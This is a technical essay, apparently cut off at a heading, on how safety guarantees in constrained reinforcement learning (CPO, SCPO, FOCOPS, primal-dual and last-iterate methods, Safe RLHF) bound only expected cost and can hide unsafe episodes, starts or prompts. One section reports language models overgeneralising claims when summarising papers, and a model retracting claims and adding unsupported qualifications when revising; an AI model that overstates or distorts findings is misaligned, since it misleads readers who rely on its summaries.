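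Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and κ = 0.01 in their experiments, which gives a slack of about 5,600ε. In one of their tasks, Point-Gather, the agent collects apples and avoids eight bombs. Each bomb it collects costs 1, so an episode can cost at most 8. The budget is 0.1. Once ε exceeds about 0.0014, the budget plus the slack is more than 8, so any policy satisfies the bound.

An algorithm with a loose bound can still behave well. In their own runs, the average cost stayed close to the limit, though the proposition does not explain why. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that bounds of this type loosen as γ approaches 1, unless the step size shrinks to compensate.

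### What discounting hides

Because J_C is a discounted cost, harm late in an episode barely affects it. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 is multiplied by less than 0.01. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, an agent that is unsafe at every step from step 500 to the end of a 1,000-step episode has a discounted cost of about 0.65, which is less than the cost of a single unsafe step at the start.

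With a budget of 25, a policy can stay safe for the first 138 steps and then spend the remaining 862 steps in unsafe states. Its discounted cost is 24.98, so it meets the budget. It can do this in every episode, so even a true worst-case limit on discounted cost would allow it.

Discounting keeps the total cost finite when a task has no fixed end. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted cost also equals the expected undiscounted cost of a task that has a 1% chance of ending after each step. That γ therefore suits tasks that last about 100 steps, but it is misleading for a task that always lasts 1,000. With Achiam and colleagues' γ of 0.995, a cost at step 500 counts for about 8% of its full value. Their longest task, in which a simulated humanoid runs, lasts 1,000 steps, and a cost at the last step counts for 0.7%.

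### From the guaranteed update to the program

The 2017 paper describes three versions of the update, and its claims make most sense when the reader knows which version each one fits.

| Version | How it limits cost | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Update with a penalty | Predicted cost, plus a penalty that grows with the distance from the old policy, must be within d | Expected cost within d after every update, if the first policy meets the budget |
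| Update with a step size | Predicted cost must be within d, and the distance must be at most κ | Expected cost within d plus the slack (Proposition 2) |
| The program used in the experiments | Estimates of the predicted cost and the distance must meet the same limits | Nothing, because the proofs leave out errors in the estimates |

In the abstract, Achiam and colleagues claim guarantees of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which fits Proposition 2. In the related work section, they make the stronger claim that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". Only the update with a penalty supports that wording, and they explain that they did not use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

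The numbers show why. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, keeping the error to 1 requires a κ of about 5 billionths, roughly two million times smaller than the value in the experiments. (ε usually shrinks as the two policies get closer, so the real requirement may be less extreme.)

The program adds further errors because it uses a linear approximation of the predicted cost and a quadratic approximation of the distance, and estimates both from sampled episodes. In Ant-Gather, a four-legged robot collects apples with a cost budget of 0.2, and each update uses 100,000 steps, or about 200 full-length episodes. If the robot hits one bomb in 20% of episodes and none in the rest, the standard error of the average is about 0.03. The program's cost estimate would often be off by around 15%, even with no other source of error.

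Achiam and colleagues add several safeguards. The program shrinks a proposed step until the estimates meet the limits. If no permitted step brings the predicted cost within budget, it takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost, and Proposition 2 does not cover this step. In most tasks, the program also adds a margin of safety by including in the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In the paper's closing discussion, they accurately describe the program as approximating the guaranteed algorithm and approximately satisfying the constraints.

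### How later papers describe CPO

Some later descriptions of CPO keep the qualifications. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes CPO's constraint as a local one on expected cost. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) refers to expected cost and adds that CPO uses an approximate algorithm in practice. Zaccaria, Sartor and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)*, keep the word "near" from the original abstract and warn that the approximations may produce policies that break the constraint.

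Other descriptions are shorter and easier to misread. In its summary of CPO, *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, says the algorithm "has a worst-case cost violation guarantee" but does not mention that the cost is an expectation. *CSPO* (2026) says CPO's step "enforces feasibility at each iteration". *CAPSULE* (2026) says CPO "enforces safety constraints", but ends the same paragraph by noting that CPO and similar methods are safe only in expectation and may still violate constraints.

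*ProSh* (2025) states that methods such as CPO give no formal guarantee that an update is safe. This is compatible with Proposition 2, despite seeming to contradict these descriptions, because the proposition limits the excess over the budget without guaranteeing that it is zero.

Achiam and colleagues are open about bounding an average. Their introduction explains that a CMDP constrains expectations of costs, and the formula in Proposition 2 contains J_C, which they define as an expectation. Their use of "worst case" is also standard in optimisation, where a worst-case bound holds whenever the theorem's conditions are met. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove the same bound for a related algorithm under the title "Worst-case Bound on Updating Constraint-satisfying Policies". Their second theorem covers policies that already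 exceed the cost limit, and its bound is looser the further the policy is over that limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) also has a proposition on "worst-case constraint violation".

Specialists who know this convention are unlikely to be misled, but other readers may be, partly because of the motivating examples. Achiam and colleagues begin with a factory robot that might harm people working nearby, and most readers would want a guarantee there that covers every episode.

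### The worst step, averaged over episodes

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, use "worst-case" in a sense closer to the everyday one. The abstract says that their algorithm, SCPO, satisfies constraints "in expectation", and in the next sentence that "the worst-case safety violation is bounded". Both phrases describe a single quantity, the expected maximum cost:

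E[ max(c_1, …, c_T) ] ≤ w

where w is the limit. The maximum picks out the worst step of each episode, and the expectation then averages over episodes.

Methods such as CPO work with sums, so SCPO has to turn the maximum into a sum. It stores the highest cost so far in the episode and records only the increases in that maximum. For example, costs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 give increases of 0.2, 0 and 0.3, which add up to the maximum of 0.5.

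The strength of this guarantee depends on the costs. If every unsafe step costs 1 and every safe step costs 0, the maximum is 1 in any episode with an unsafe step. The expected maximum is then the probability of at least one unsafe step, so a limit of 0.1 is a chance constraint, which is stronger than "in expectation" suggests. But if costs vary in size, the same limit allows a cost of 10 in one episode out of 100.

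The expected maximum also does not depend on how long the harm lasts. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the 90/10 policy's expected maximum is 0.1, and it would still be 0.1 if the bad episodes contained one unsafe step instead of 100.

SCPO's main safety proposition has no slack. Like CPO's update with a penalty, SCPO's update adds a margin for error to the predicted cost before comparing it with the limit. For episodes of 1,000 steps and κ = 0.01, the margin is about 141ε. The implementation again relies on approximations, and it takes a recovery step when no update satisfies the constraint.

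Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero in their experiments. If costs are never negative, an expected maximum of zero means that unsafe steps have probability zero, which would make the proposition a very strong guarantee. But in one navigation task, the expected maximum ranged from about 0.01 to 0.05 during training, so the program had not solved the problem that the proposition is about.

In their paper's limitations section, Zhao and colleagues write that their theoretical results hold only in expectation and that violations are still possible during deployment. They leave bounding the highest possible cost to future work.

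### A bound on a policy that the agent does not run

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, claim an "approximate upper bound for worst-case constraint violation throughout training" for their algorithm, FOCOPS. Each update has two stages. The algorithm starts from an ideal new policy π*, which need not be one that the neural network can represent. The probability that π* gives to an action is proportional to

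π_k(action) × exp( (extra reward − ν × extra cost) / λ )

An action becomes more likely if it earns more reward than usual and less likely if it incurs more cost. The number ν sets the weight on cost, and λ controls how sharply the policy changes. In the second stage, the algorithm trains the neural network to match π*.

CPO's bound applies to π* if the old policy meets the budget, but the agent runs an imitation of π*, which the bound does not cover. FOCOPS also uses a fixed λ and adjusts ν by a rule of thumb, so the policy it tries to imitate is not exactly π* either. It avoids two sources of error in CPO's program, the approximations of the update and of a large matrix inverse, but sampling errors remain. A summary that drops the word "approximate" from the abstract therefore changes the claim.

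### A worst case over cost distributions

Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's approach from the mean to the probability of exceeding the budget. They use Cantelli's inequality, which limits this probability by means of the mean μ and the variance σ² of an episode's cost. If μ is below d, then

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²)

This limit is a worst case over all cost distributions with the same mean and variance. The 90/10 policy has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900, so with a budget of 25, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of exceeding the budget to 80%, although the true probability is 10%. A designer who allows a failure rate of 10% would reject this policy based on that limit, even though the policy meets the requirement.

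The paper also has a "worst-case" theorem about training, which limits how far one update can overshoot the stricter constraint. Like CPO's bound, it has (1 − γ)² in the denominator and doesn't account for estimation errors. Tangri and Calliess state that none of their updates guarantees that the failure probability stays within its limit. They use "worst-case" in two senses in consecutive sentences about earlier work, writing that CPO guarantees "worst-case limits on training-time violations" and then contrasting its "average-case expected costs" with their own "worst-case tail risk".

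### How often do summaries lose the qualification?

No study appears to have measured how often readers mistake an expected-cost guarantee for a worst-case one. The descriptions of CPO above show that short summaries can omit the word "expected", but they are too few to show how common this is. Research on other subjects gives some reason for concern.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific and medical texts. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, made broader claims than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. For a set of medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher for models than for human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds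 of a broad generalisation. Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

These figures do not apply directly to theorems, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted three kinds of change: dropping a quantity such as "75%" or "many", moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. A summary that changes "the policy's expected cost is within budget" to "the policy stays within budget" may involve none of these.

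Mathematical papers may also use fewer hedging words to warn readers. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate claims in abstracts from many fields. Hedging words were less common in two journals, *Fractal and Fractional* and *Electronics*, perhaps because mathematical results are certain and don't need them. Proposition 2 fits this explanation, because it is certain given its assumptions and adding "may" would be wrong. Its qualification is in the definition of J_C, which a summary can easily leave out.

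In *RIGOURATE*, the study closest to this field, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers. They used eight language models to score how far each claim goes beyond its paper's evidence. In a check on 30 claims, the scores agreed fairly well with those of two human experts. But the study covers machine learning in general and does not assess safety guarantees separately.

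Newer models may behave differently from those that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9% of the original claims, compared with 0.2% for GPT-4o, and often added qualifications that the paragraph did not support. When asked only to polish the text, it added almost none. The study tested revisions rather than summaries, so it does not show whether a current model would keep the word "expected" when summarising a theorem.

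## Does the promise hold during training or only for the finished policy?

CPO's bound applies after every update, and OptPess-LP's guarantee covers every policy the agent runs while learning. Many other theorems about CMDPs cover less. Some limit a total over all of training, and others apply only to a policy obtained at the end. The table lists four common promises, where π_k is the policy in episode k of a training run with K episodes.

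| Promise | Formula | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy is safe | J_C(π_k) ≤ d for every k | Costly episodes, if the policy's average is within budget |
| The total violation is small | The sum of the excesses J_C(π_k) − d stays below a stated bound | Some unsafe policies, possibly including the last |
| The average of the iterates is safe | [J_C(π_1) + … + J_C(π_K)] / K ≤ d | Unsafe policies in half of all episodes, if the others offset them |
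| The last iterate is safe | J_C(π_K) ≤ d | Any amount of harm during training |

A small total excess over the budget during training does not make the last policy safe. Suppose the budget is 25 and training runs for 1,000 episodes, with one policy per episode. If the first 999 policies have an expected cost of 25 and the last has 1,000, the total excess is 975, which averages less than 1 per episode, but the finished policy's expected cost is 40 times the budget. The total can also be large when the last policy is safe. If the first 999 policies have an expected cost of 100 and the last has 25, the finished policy meets the budget, but the total excess is 74,925. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) warn that these kinds of guarantee are "not interchangeable".

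### A price on cost

The gap between the average policy and the last one comes largely from the way the most popular algorithms work. They are called Lagrangian or primal-dual methods, and they put a price λ on each unit of cost. The agent then tries to maximise

E[R] − λ (E[C] − d)

The algorithm adjusts the price as it learns:

1. It runs the current policy and estimates its expected reward and cost.
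2. It shifts the policy towards actions whose future reward, minus λ times their future cost, is high.
3. It changes the price to max(0, λ + η (J_C(π_k) − d)), where η is a small step size. The price rises if the policy was over budget and falls if it was under.
4. It returns to the first step with the new policy and price.

The policy is the "primal" variable, and the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily the safety cost is penalized, is the "dual" variable. In a purely dual method, the agent finds the best policy for each new value of the multiplier instead of only moving towards it.

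The Lagrange multiplier, which is the penalty per unit of expected cost, may never settle. Suppose the agent has two policies to choose from. The risky one earns a reward of 9 at an expected cost of 50, and the cautious one has a reward and a cost of 0. The cost budget is 25, the step size η is 0.002, and the multiplier starts at 0.15. The risky policy's reward minus its penalty is 9 − 50 × 0.15 = 1.5, so the agent uses it. That policy is 25 over budget, so the multiplier rises by 0.002 × 25 = 0.05 to 0.20. The risky policy is now worth −1, so the agent switches to the cautious one. That policy is 25 under budget, so the multiplier falls back to 0.15, and the cycle repeats for as long as training lasts.

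The best solution is to use each policy half the time, for an average reward of 4.5 at an expected cost of exactly 25. But no penalty per unit of cost makes the agent favor this mixture. At a penalty of 0.18, the two policies and every mixture of them score the same. Below 0.18 the risky policy scores highest, and above 0.18 the cautious one does. A smaller step size keeps the penalty closer to 0.18, but the expected cost still jumps between 50 and 0.

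A primal-dual method changes its policy gradually, so the expected cost usually rises and falls smoothly rather than jumping. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) shows these oscillations in a problem with only two actions. In simulations with five states and five actions in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur et al., 2024), a larger step size made the oscillations faster, but changing the step size did not make them smaller.

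### Signed and strong violation

In signed violation, Σ_k (J_C(π_k) − d), policies under the budget offset policies over it, while strong violation, Σ_k (J_C(π_k) − d)₊, sums only the excesses.

Suppose the agent in the example trains for 1,000 episodes. In 500 of them the policy is 25 over budget, and in the other 500 it is 25 under. The signed violation is 500 × 25 − 500 × 25 = 0. The strong violation counts only the first 500, so it is 12,500. An algorithm can therefore have zero signed violation even though half of its policies have a cost of twice the budget. The order of the episodes does not matter, so 500 risky episodes in a row followed by 500 cautious ones also give a total of 0.

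Unlike a bound on signed violation, a bound on strong violation limits how many policies can exceed the budget by ε or more. Each such policy adds at least ε to the sum, so if the strong violation is at most V, there are at most V/ε of them. With V = 12,500 and ε = 25, the limit is 500, which is the true number here.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* defines constraint violation as (Σ_k (J_C(π_k) − d))₊. Like the formula for PMD-PD-Zero, this takes the positive part only after summing, so policies with expected cost below d offset those above it, and the violation is 0 in the alternating example.

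Papers also use different names for the two sums. Some call them weak and strong regret, and *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) calls the strong version "hard constraint violation". Its theorem allows this violation to grow roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. A reader who understands "hard constraint" in Zuo and Stradi's sense would expect no violation.

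### Can a primal-dual method avoid offsetting?

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) made the distinction between the two sums prominent in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. They analysed four algorithms for an agent that learns in an unknown system with finitely many states and actions. Two of the algorithms, OptCMDP and a variant that needs less computation, solve a complete linear programme before each episode. They proved that strong violation under these two grows roughly as √K, where K is the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode tends to zero. They could prove this only for signed violation in the case of their dual and primal-dual algorithms. They called the problem "cancellation of errors" and left open whether Lagrangian methods could do better.

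The question matters because linear programmes take a lot of computation to solve when problems are large. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps per episode, the one in OptCMDP has about 2 million variables, and the number grows with the square of the number of states. Practical algorithms for large problems mostly use Lagrange multipliers instead. Efroni and colleagues suspected that the weaker result reflected how these methods behave rather than a gap in the proof, and the oscillation supports this.

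*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first partial answer. Its dual algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost. In the example with two policies, this removes the tie at a Lagrange multiplier of 0.18, because using each policy half the time now scores better than using either one alone. The strong violation again grows roughly as √K. But the agent must start with a policy known to be strictly safe, and it runs only this policy for an initial period. Each later update also requires solving a harder optimisation problem than in the standard dual method.

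Müller and colleagues answered the question in 2024 for primal-dual methods that start without a known safe policy. Their algorithm adds two regularisation terms to stabilise learning. One rewards the agent for choosing its actions more randomly, so that a small change in the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) shifts the action probabilities slightly instead of switching the agent between extremes. The other pulls the penalty weight slightly towards zero at every step. Together they damp the oscillation, but they also move the solution away from the best policy, so longer runs use weaker regularisation.

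They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the strong violation grows at most as K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. Because the exponent is below 1, the average excess per episode tends to zero, but very slowly. Halving the bound on that average takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a bound of √K.

In the simulations, the standard primal-dual method did better on signed violation, while the regularised one did better on strong violation. A designer who looked only at the signed total would have picked the standard method, which kept violating the constraint. Müller and colleagues chose the step sizes by experiment, because the theorem's step sizes would have taken many more episodes to show a benefit.

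Later algorithms have better rates. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, list two from 2025 whose strong violation grows roughly as √K. Neither needs a known safe policy, but their convergence results are for averages of the iterates. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* obtains a similar rate for problems with too many states to list. It changes how the penalty weight is updated so that only estimated violations accumulate, and compliance in one episode no longer offsets a violation in another.

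### The average policy is a lottery

Before these results, the usual guarantee for a primal-dual method applied to the average of its iterates. To use that guarantee, the designer stores every policy from training and picks one at random to run. The result is called a mixture policy. In the alternating example, the mixture has an expected cost of 25, which exactly meets the budget.

This average is also taken over the random choice of policy. If the designer draws a new policy before every episode, about half of the episodes use the risky policy. If the designer draws once and installs the result in a robot, the robot has a 50% chance of having an expected cost of 50 for as long as it is used. Lu and colleagues point out that any single policy in the mixture may violate the constraints significantly.

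Most designers do neither and usually keep only the last policy, because storing thousands of neural networks takes a lot of memory. The mixture's guarantee does not cover that policy. In the example, the last policy is the risky one or the cautious one depending on whether training stops after an odd or an even number of episodes. Tran and colleagues note that the guarantee also does not cover a policy made by averaging the parameters of the stored policies.

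### Guarantees for the last policy

A last-iterate guarantee covers the policy that the designer keeps. It usually has the form J_C(π_K) ≤ d + ε, with a similar limit on the loss of reward. The theorem gives the number of episodes needed for a chosen error ε. The table compares results for agents that must explore an unknown system, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem. The episode counts come from Tran and colleagues.

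| Algorithm | Growth of strong violation over K episodes | Episodes for a last policy within ε | Factor for halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (2020) | √K | No guarantee | – |
| OptAug-CMDP (2023) | √K | No guarantee | – |
| Regularised primal-dual (2024) | K^0.93 | ε^−14 | 16,384 |
| FlexDOME, by Zuo, Wang and He (2026) | Nearly constant | ε^−6 | 64 |
| Online RPGPD, by Tran and colleagues (2026), reusing all past data | No bound stated | ε^−6 | 64 |
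| Online RPGPD, with fresh data for each update | No bound stated | ε^−10 | 1,024 |

Tran and colleagues improve the 2024 analysis's bound from ε^−14 to ε^−6. The 2024 proof requires the maximum Lagrange multiplier to grow as ε shrinks, which forces the regularisation to be on the order of ε². Tran and colleagues show that a fixed maximum is enough, so the regularisation can be on the order of ε. This stronger regularisation makes the policy and multiplier settle faster, which reduces the number of episodes. FlexDOME had already reached ε^−6 with a different method, but the newer result also covers problems with too many states to list, and its algorithm does not have to build a model of the environment. A known lower bound is ε^−2, so there may be room for further improvement.

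The theorem by Tran and colleagues has several conditions:

- At least one policy must satisfy every constraint with some slack ξ. The algorithm uses ξ to set the maximum price.
- In the main version, the rewards, the constraint scores and the transition probabilities must be linear functions of features that the designer knows. A second version allows more general functions, under a similar condition.
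- The class of policies must be able to represent each update closely. If it cannot, an additional error remains however long training lasts.
- The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The third condition is hard to meet. The additional error is on the order of H^(5/3) × (a/ξ)^(1/3), where H is the number of steps in an episode and a measures how badly the policy class represents an update. With H = 10, ξ = 1 and a = 0.001, this comes to about 4.6, while the total score in an episode is at most 10.

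The number of episodes in the bound is also far too large to be practical. For a problem with finitely many states, the bound contains the factor H^16 / (ξ^6 ε^6), which is 10²² when H = 10, ξ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The theorem shows only that this many episodes is sufficient, so far fewer may be enough. In an experiment with 15,000 policy updates, the regularised method oscillated much less than the standard one. The main plot shows a single seed for each way of collecting data, because averaging over seeds can hide oscillation in individual runs.

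Lu and colleagues report a lower exponent, ε^−3.5, but it is not comparable with those in the table because they count evaluations of the policy gradient (the direction in which to change the policy) and assume each one is exact. An agent that has to estimate its expected cost from experience needs many episodes for each evaluation.

### What "near-constant" violation means

FlexDOME has the best bound on strong violation in the table. Like OptPess-PrimalDual, it tightens the budget by a margin that shrinks during training. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the margin in episode k is proportional to k^(−1/6), so after a million episodes it is about a tenth of its initial size.

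Earlier methods with a shrinking margin needed only the sum of the margins to offset the sum of the errors, which is enough for signed violation. For strong violation, an overly cautious policy cannot make up for an unsafe one, so the margin has to exceed the error in each episode. Zuo and colleagues therefore choose a margin that shrinks no faster than any of the errors in their analysis. Once it exceeds them all, later policies add nothing to the strong violation. This caution reduces reward, and the total shortfall compared with the best safe policy grows as K^(5/6) over K episodes. For a million episodes, that is 100,000 times a constant, compared with 1,000 times a constant if the shortfall grew as √K.

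"Near-constant" describes how the bound grows with the number of episodes, but the constant can be very large. In the early phase, when the margin may exceed the slack, the proof allows every policy the maximum possible violation, H. This phase lasts on the order of (H³B)³ episodes, ignoring a logarithm, where B depends on the size of the problem. Even if B were 1, with five-step episodes (H = 5) the phase would last about 2 million episodes and the permitted strong violation would be almost 10 million.

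The experiments used episodes of five steps. Zuo and colleagues found the theoretical margin too cautious, so they multiplied it by 0.00001. With the smaller margin, FlexDOME kept its violation close to zero over five seeds, while two other primal-dual methods oscillated. This is good evidence that the design works, but the theorem does not cover a margin that small.

The last-iterate theorem is unusual because it guarantees exactly zero violation after enough iterations, rather than violation of at most ε. It uses fixed step sizes and margins that depend on ε, while the theorem on strong violation uses step sizes and margins that shrink over time. A designer therefore cannot assume that the same settings will give both guarantees.

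### Stopping before the end

Some papers prove only that an algorithm converges, which means that the violation tends to zero as training continues without limit. Such a theorem does not limit the violation in any particular episode, and it can hold for an algorithm that is unsafe for its first billion episodes and safe afterwards. For example, suppose the policy in episode k has an expected cost of 25 + 5,000/k. The expected cost converges to the budget of 25, but it is 75 in episode 100 and 30 in episode 1,000, and every policy is over budget.

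A theorem with an explicit number of episodes is more useful, but it applies to the planned length of training. The 2024 algorithm by Müller and colleagues sets its step size and regularisation according to K, the planned number of episodes. Suppose a problem has five steps per episode, one constraint and a slack of 1, and training is planned for 10 million episodes. One term in the error bound measures how far the initial policy and Lagrange multiplier are from the ones the algorithm is approaching. This term shrinks by only 4% after 1 million episodes and by about a third after all 10 million, so the theorem guarantees little about the last policy even when training runs to the end.

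Bounds on total violation can be more robust to early stopping. The bounds of Efroni and colleagues hold at every point during a planned run of K episodes. But the limit stays on the order of √K even if the run is cut short, so stopping early allows a larger average violation. With a planned run of a million episodes and a constant of 1, the limit is 1,000. This allows an average violation of 0.001 per episode over the whole run, but 1 per episode if the designer stops after 1,000 episodes.

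Designers stop training early for reasons such as limited computing power or a reward that no longer improves. If expected cost is oscillating, stopping when reward is highest is likely to select an unsafe policy, because policies that exceed the cost limit often earn the most reward.

### Two kinds of averaging

Under strong violation, one policy's low cost can't offset another's high cost, but each J_C is still an average over episodes. An agent that runs the 90/10 policy throughout training therefore has zero strong violation with a budget of 25. Every other result in this section also limits only an average over episodes, including the last-iterate theorems and the guarantee that every policy in training is safe.

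The examples in these papers can obscure the fact that each policy's safety is still measured in expectation. Müller and colleagues write that driving overly safely in the next episode does not make up for crashing a vehicle into a wall. Their measure prevents a cautious policy from offsetting a reckless one, but a single policy's safe trips can still offset its crashes. When they describe their algorithm as approximately safe in "most episodes", they mean that most of its policies have an expected violation below ε.

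Zuo and colleagues use automated anaesthesia to argue for measuring strong violation, since a few severe breaches of a limit may cause irreversible harm. That is a good reason not to let one policy's low cost offset another's high cost. It applies equally to patients treated under the same policy, but the paper's constraint on expected cost lets low costs for some patients offset high costs for others.

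Strong violation is also hard to observe outside a simulation. These algorithms typically change the policy after every episode, so a designer with a real robot sees only one cost for each policy. If that cost is 100, the policy may be the 90/10 one, which is within budget, or one that costs 100 every time. Tran and colleagues could measure each policy's violation because they built the test environment and could compute every expected cost exactly.

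## What can an average over starting states or prompts hide?

Patients who need an anaesthetic differ before treatment begins. Some are young and healthy, and others have a weak heart. In a CMDP, such differences belong to the starting state, which the model draws at random from a fixed distribution before each episode. J_C averages over that draw as well as over everything that happens afterwards:

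J_C = Σ_s p(s) × V(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and V(s) is the policy's expected cost from that start.

A policy can meet its budget while being unsafe from some starting states. Suppose the budget is 25, and the policy has an expected cost of 10 from 95% of starts and 300 from the other 5%. Its overall expected cost, J_C, is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 300 = 24.5, which is within budget even though the expected cost from 5% of starts is 12 times the budget.

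The 90/10 policy may spread its bad episodes evenly over all starts, so that every start has the same risk. In the new example, the harm falls on the same starts every time. If the 5% are the patients with a weak heart, the policy is dangerous for all of them, and no patient has an expected cost equal to the average of 24.5.

If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality limits how common such starts can be. With a budget of 25, at most one start in 12 can have an expected cost of 300 or more. But a sufficiently rare start can have the highest expected cost possible in the model. A start with a probability of 0.001 and an expected cost of 1,000 adds only 1 to the average.

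### A limit for every starting state

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, object that an averaged constraint allows any particular state to be unsafe and gives the designer no way to tell which states those are. They propose a separate limit for each start:

V(s) ≤ d for every feasible starting state s

The word "feasible" is necessary because some starting states are unsafe under every policy. In their example, a car can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second, so from 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car will hit it whatever the policy does. The feasible region contains the states from which at least one policy keeps the expected cost within d, and the constraint applies only to those states.

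Ma and colleagues trained a policy on this braking task under an averaged constraint, using only starts from which the car could stop in time. When they tested it on a grid of 10,000 starts, those from which the car avoided the obstacle were a poor match for the true feasible region. A crash is unavoidable outside that region, so the mismatch must consist of starts from which the car could have stopped but didn't.

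The standard primal-dual method has a single Lagrange multiplier for the whole average. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) instead trains a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier. Each multiplier responds only to V(s) for its own state, so a low cost from one start no longer offsets a high cost from another. In theory, the multiplier grows without limit in infeasible states, which lets the designer identify them. In the experiments, Ma and colleagues treated any state with a multiplier above 2 as infeasible, as a rule of thumb.

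"Feasible Actor-Critic: Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Ensuring Statewise Safety" compares its algorithm, FAC, with three algorithms that use averaged constraints, in two simulated tasks where a robot has to avoid obstacles. At most 10% of steps were supposed to be dangerous, and an episode that exceeded this limit counted as dangerous.

| Task and measure | FAC | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
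|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button: average share of dangerous steps | 6.4% | 13.2% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| Point-Button: dangerous episodes out of 100 | 3 | 73 | 52 | 66 |
| Car-Goal: average share of dangerous steps | 6.1% | 16.7% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Car-Goal: dangerous episodes out of 100 | 8 | 77 | 69 | 47 |

Averaging explains only part of the difference, because five of the six results for the other algorithms exceeded the limit even on average. The sixth is the clearest example of an average hiding violations. PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Goal met the limit on average but exceeded it in 47 of 100 episodes. FAC stayed well below the limit on average, so some of its advantage may come from greater caution. It also earned the least reward on both tasks.

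If every start is feasible, a policy that meets the limit from each start also meets the averaged constraint, because an average of numbers that are all at most d is at most d. If some starts are infeasible, a policy that meets the limit from every feasible start can still violate the averaged constraint. For example, a policy with an expected cost of 10 from the feasible 95% of starts and 600 from the infeasible 5% satisfies the constraint in FAC, but its J_C is 39.5.

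The constraint in FAC still limits an expectation, because V(s) averages over all the episodes that can follow from s. A policy that behaves like the 90/10 policy from every start satisfies the constraint when the budget is 25. Ma and colleagues state that they address only the averaging over starts. They note that methods based on percentiles of cost account for rare bad episodes but still pool all the starts.

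### Prompts as starting states

Language models fit the same framework. The prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the finished response is the episode. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns people's preferences from their comparisons of responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high rewards.

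Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, add a second learned model that assigns each response a cost for harmfulness. They begin with a strict constraint, under which the cost must be at most zero for every prompt and every response the model might give. They then explain that guaranteeing this is "not straightforward" with reinforcement learning, and replace it with a constraint on the average:

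E[C(x, y)] ≤ −m

The average covers both prompts x and responses y, and m is a margin that the designer can adjust.

The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The cost model learns partly from safety labels, using a formula that treats a response with cost c as having a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−c)) of being harmful. That probability is 99.3% at a cost of 5, 0.7% at −5, and 0.005% at −10. Lowering the cost of a harmless response from −5 to −10 therefore makes almost no difference to safety, but it lowers the average as much as lowering the cost of a harmful response from 5 to 0.

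Because costs can be negative, Markov's inequality does not apply, and the average is a poor guide to how many responses are harmful. If 99 responses have a cost of 1 and one has a cost of −100, the average is −0.01, so a model can satisfy a limit of zero with 99% harmful responses. Dai and colleagues introduce the margin to control the probability of harmful responses, but it can still allow many of them. If the average must be at most −5 and no cost is below −20, almost 75% of responses could be harmful.

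In practice, Safe RLHF did much better than its averaged constraint guarantees. After three rounds of training, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that human labelers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This is good evidence that an averaged constraint can be a useful training signal, but the low rate was measured on one set of prompts and does not follow from the constraint.

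A model can also satisfy the averaged constraint with very uneven responses. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) report a model with a mean cost of −0.58, which meets their limit of zero, and a standard deviation of 16.70. If the costs followed a bell curve, about 49% of responses would be harmful, but they may not follow one, so the true share may be quite different. Another version had a mean cost of −9.47, but they preferred the first because it earned more reward while still meeting the limit. They describe the result as a "safety guarantee" in the abstract, although they acknowledge in the paper that the method targets expected cost and puts less emphasis on variance.

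### Safety compensation

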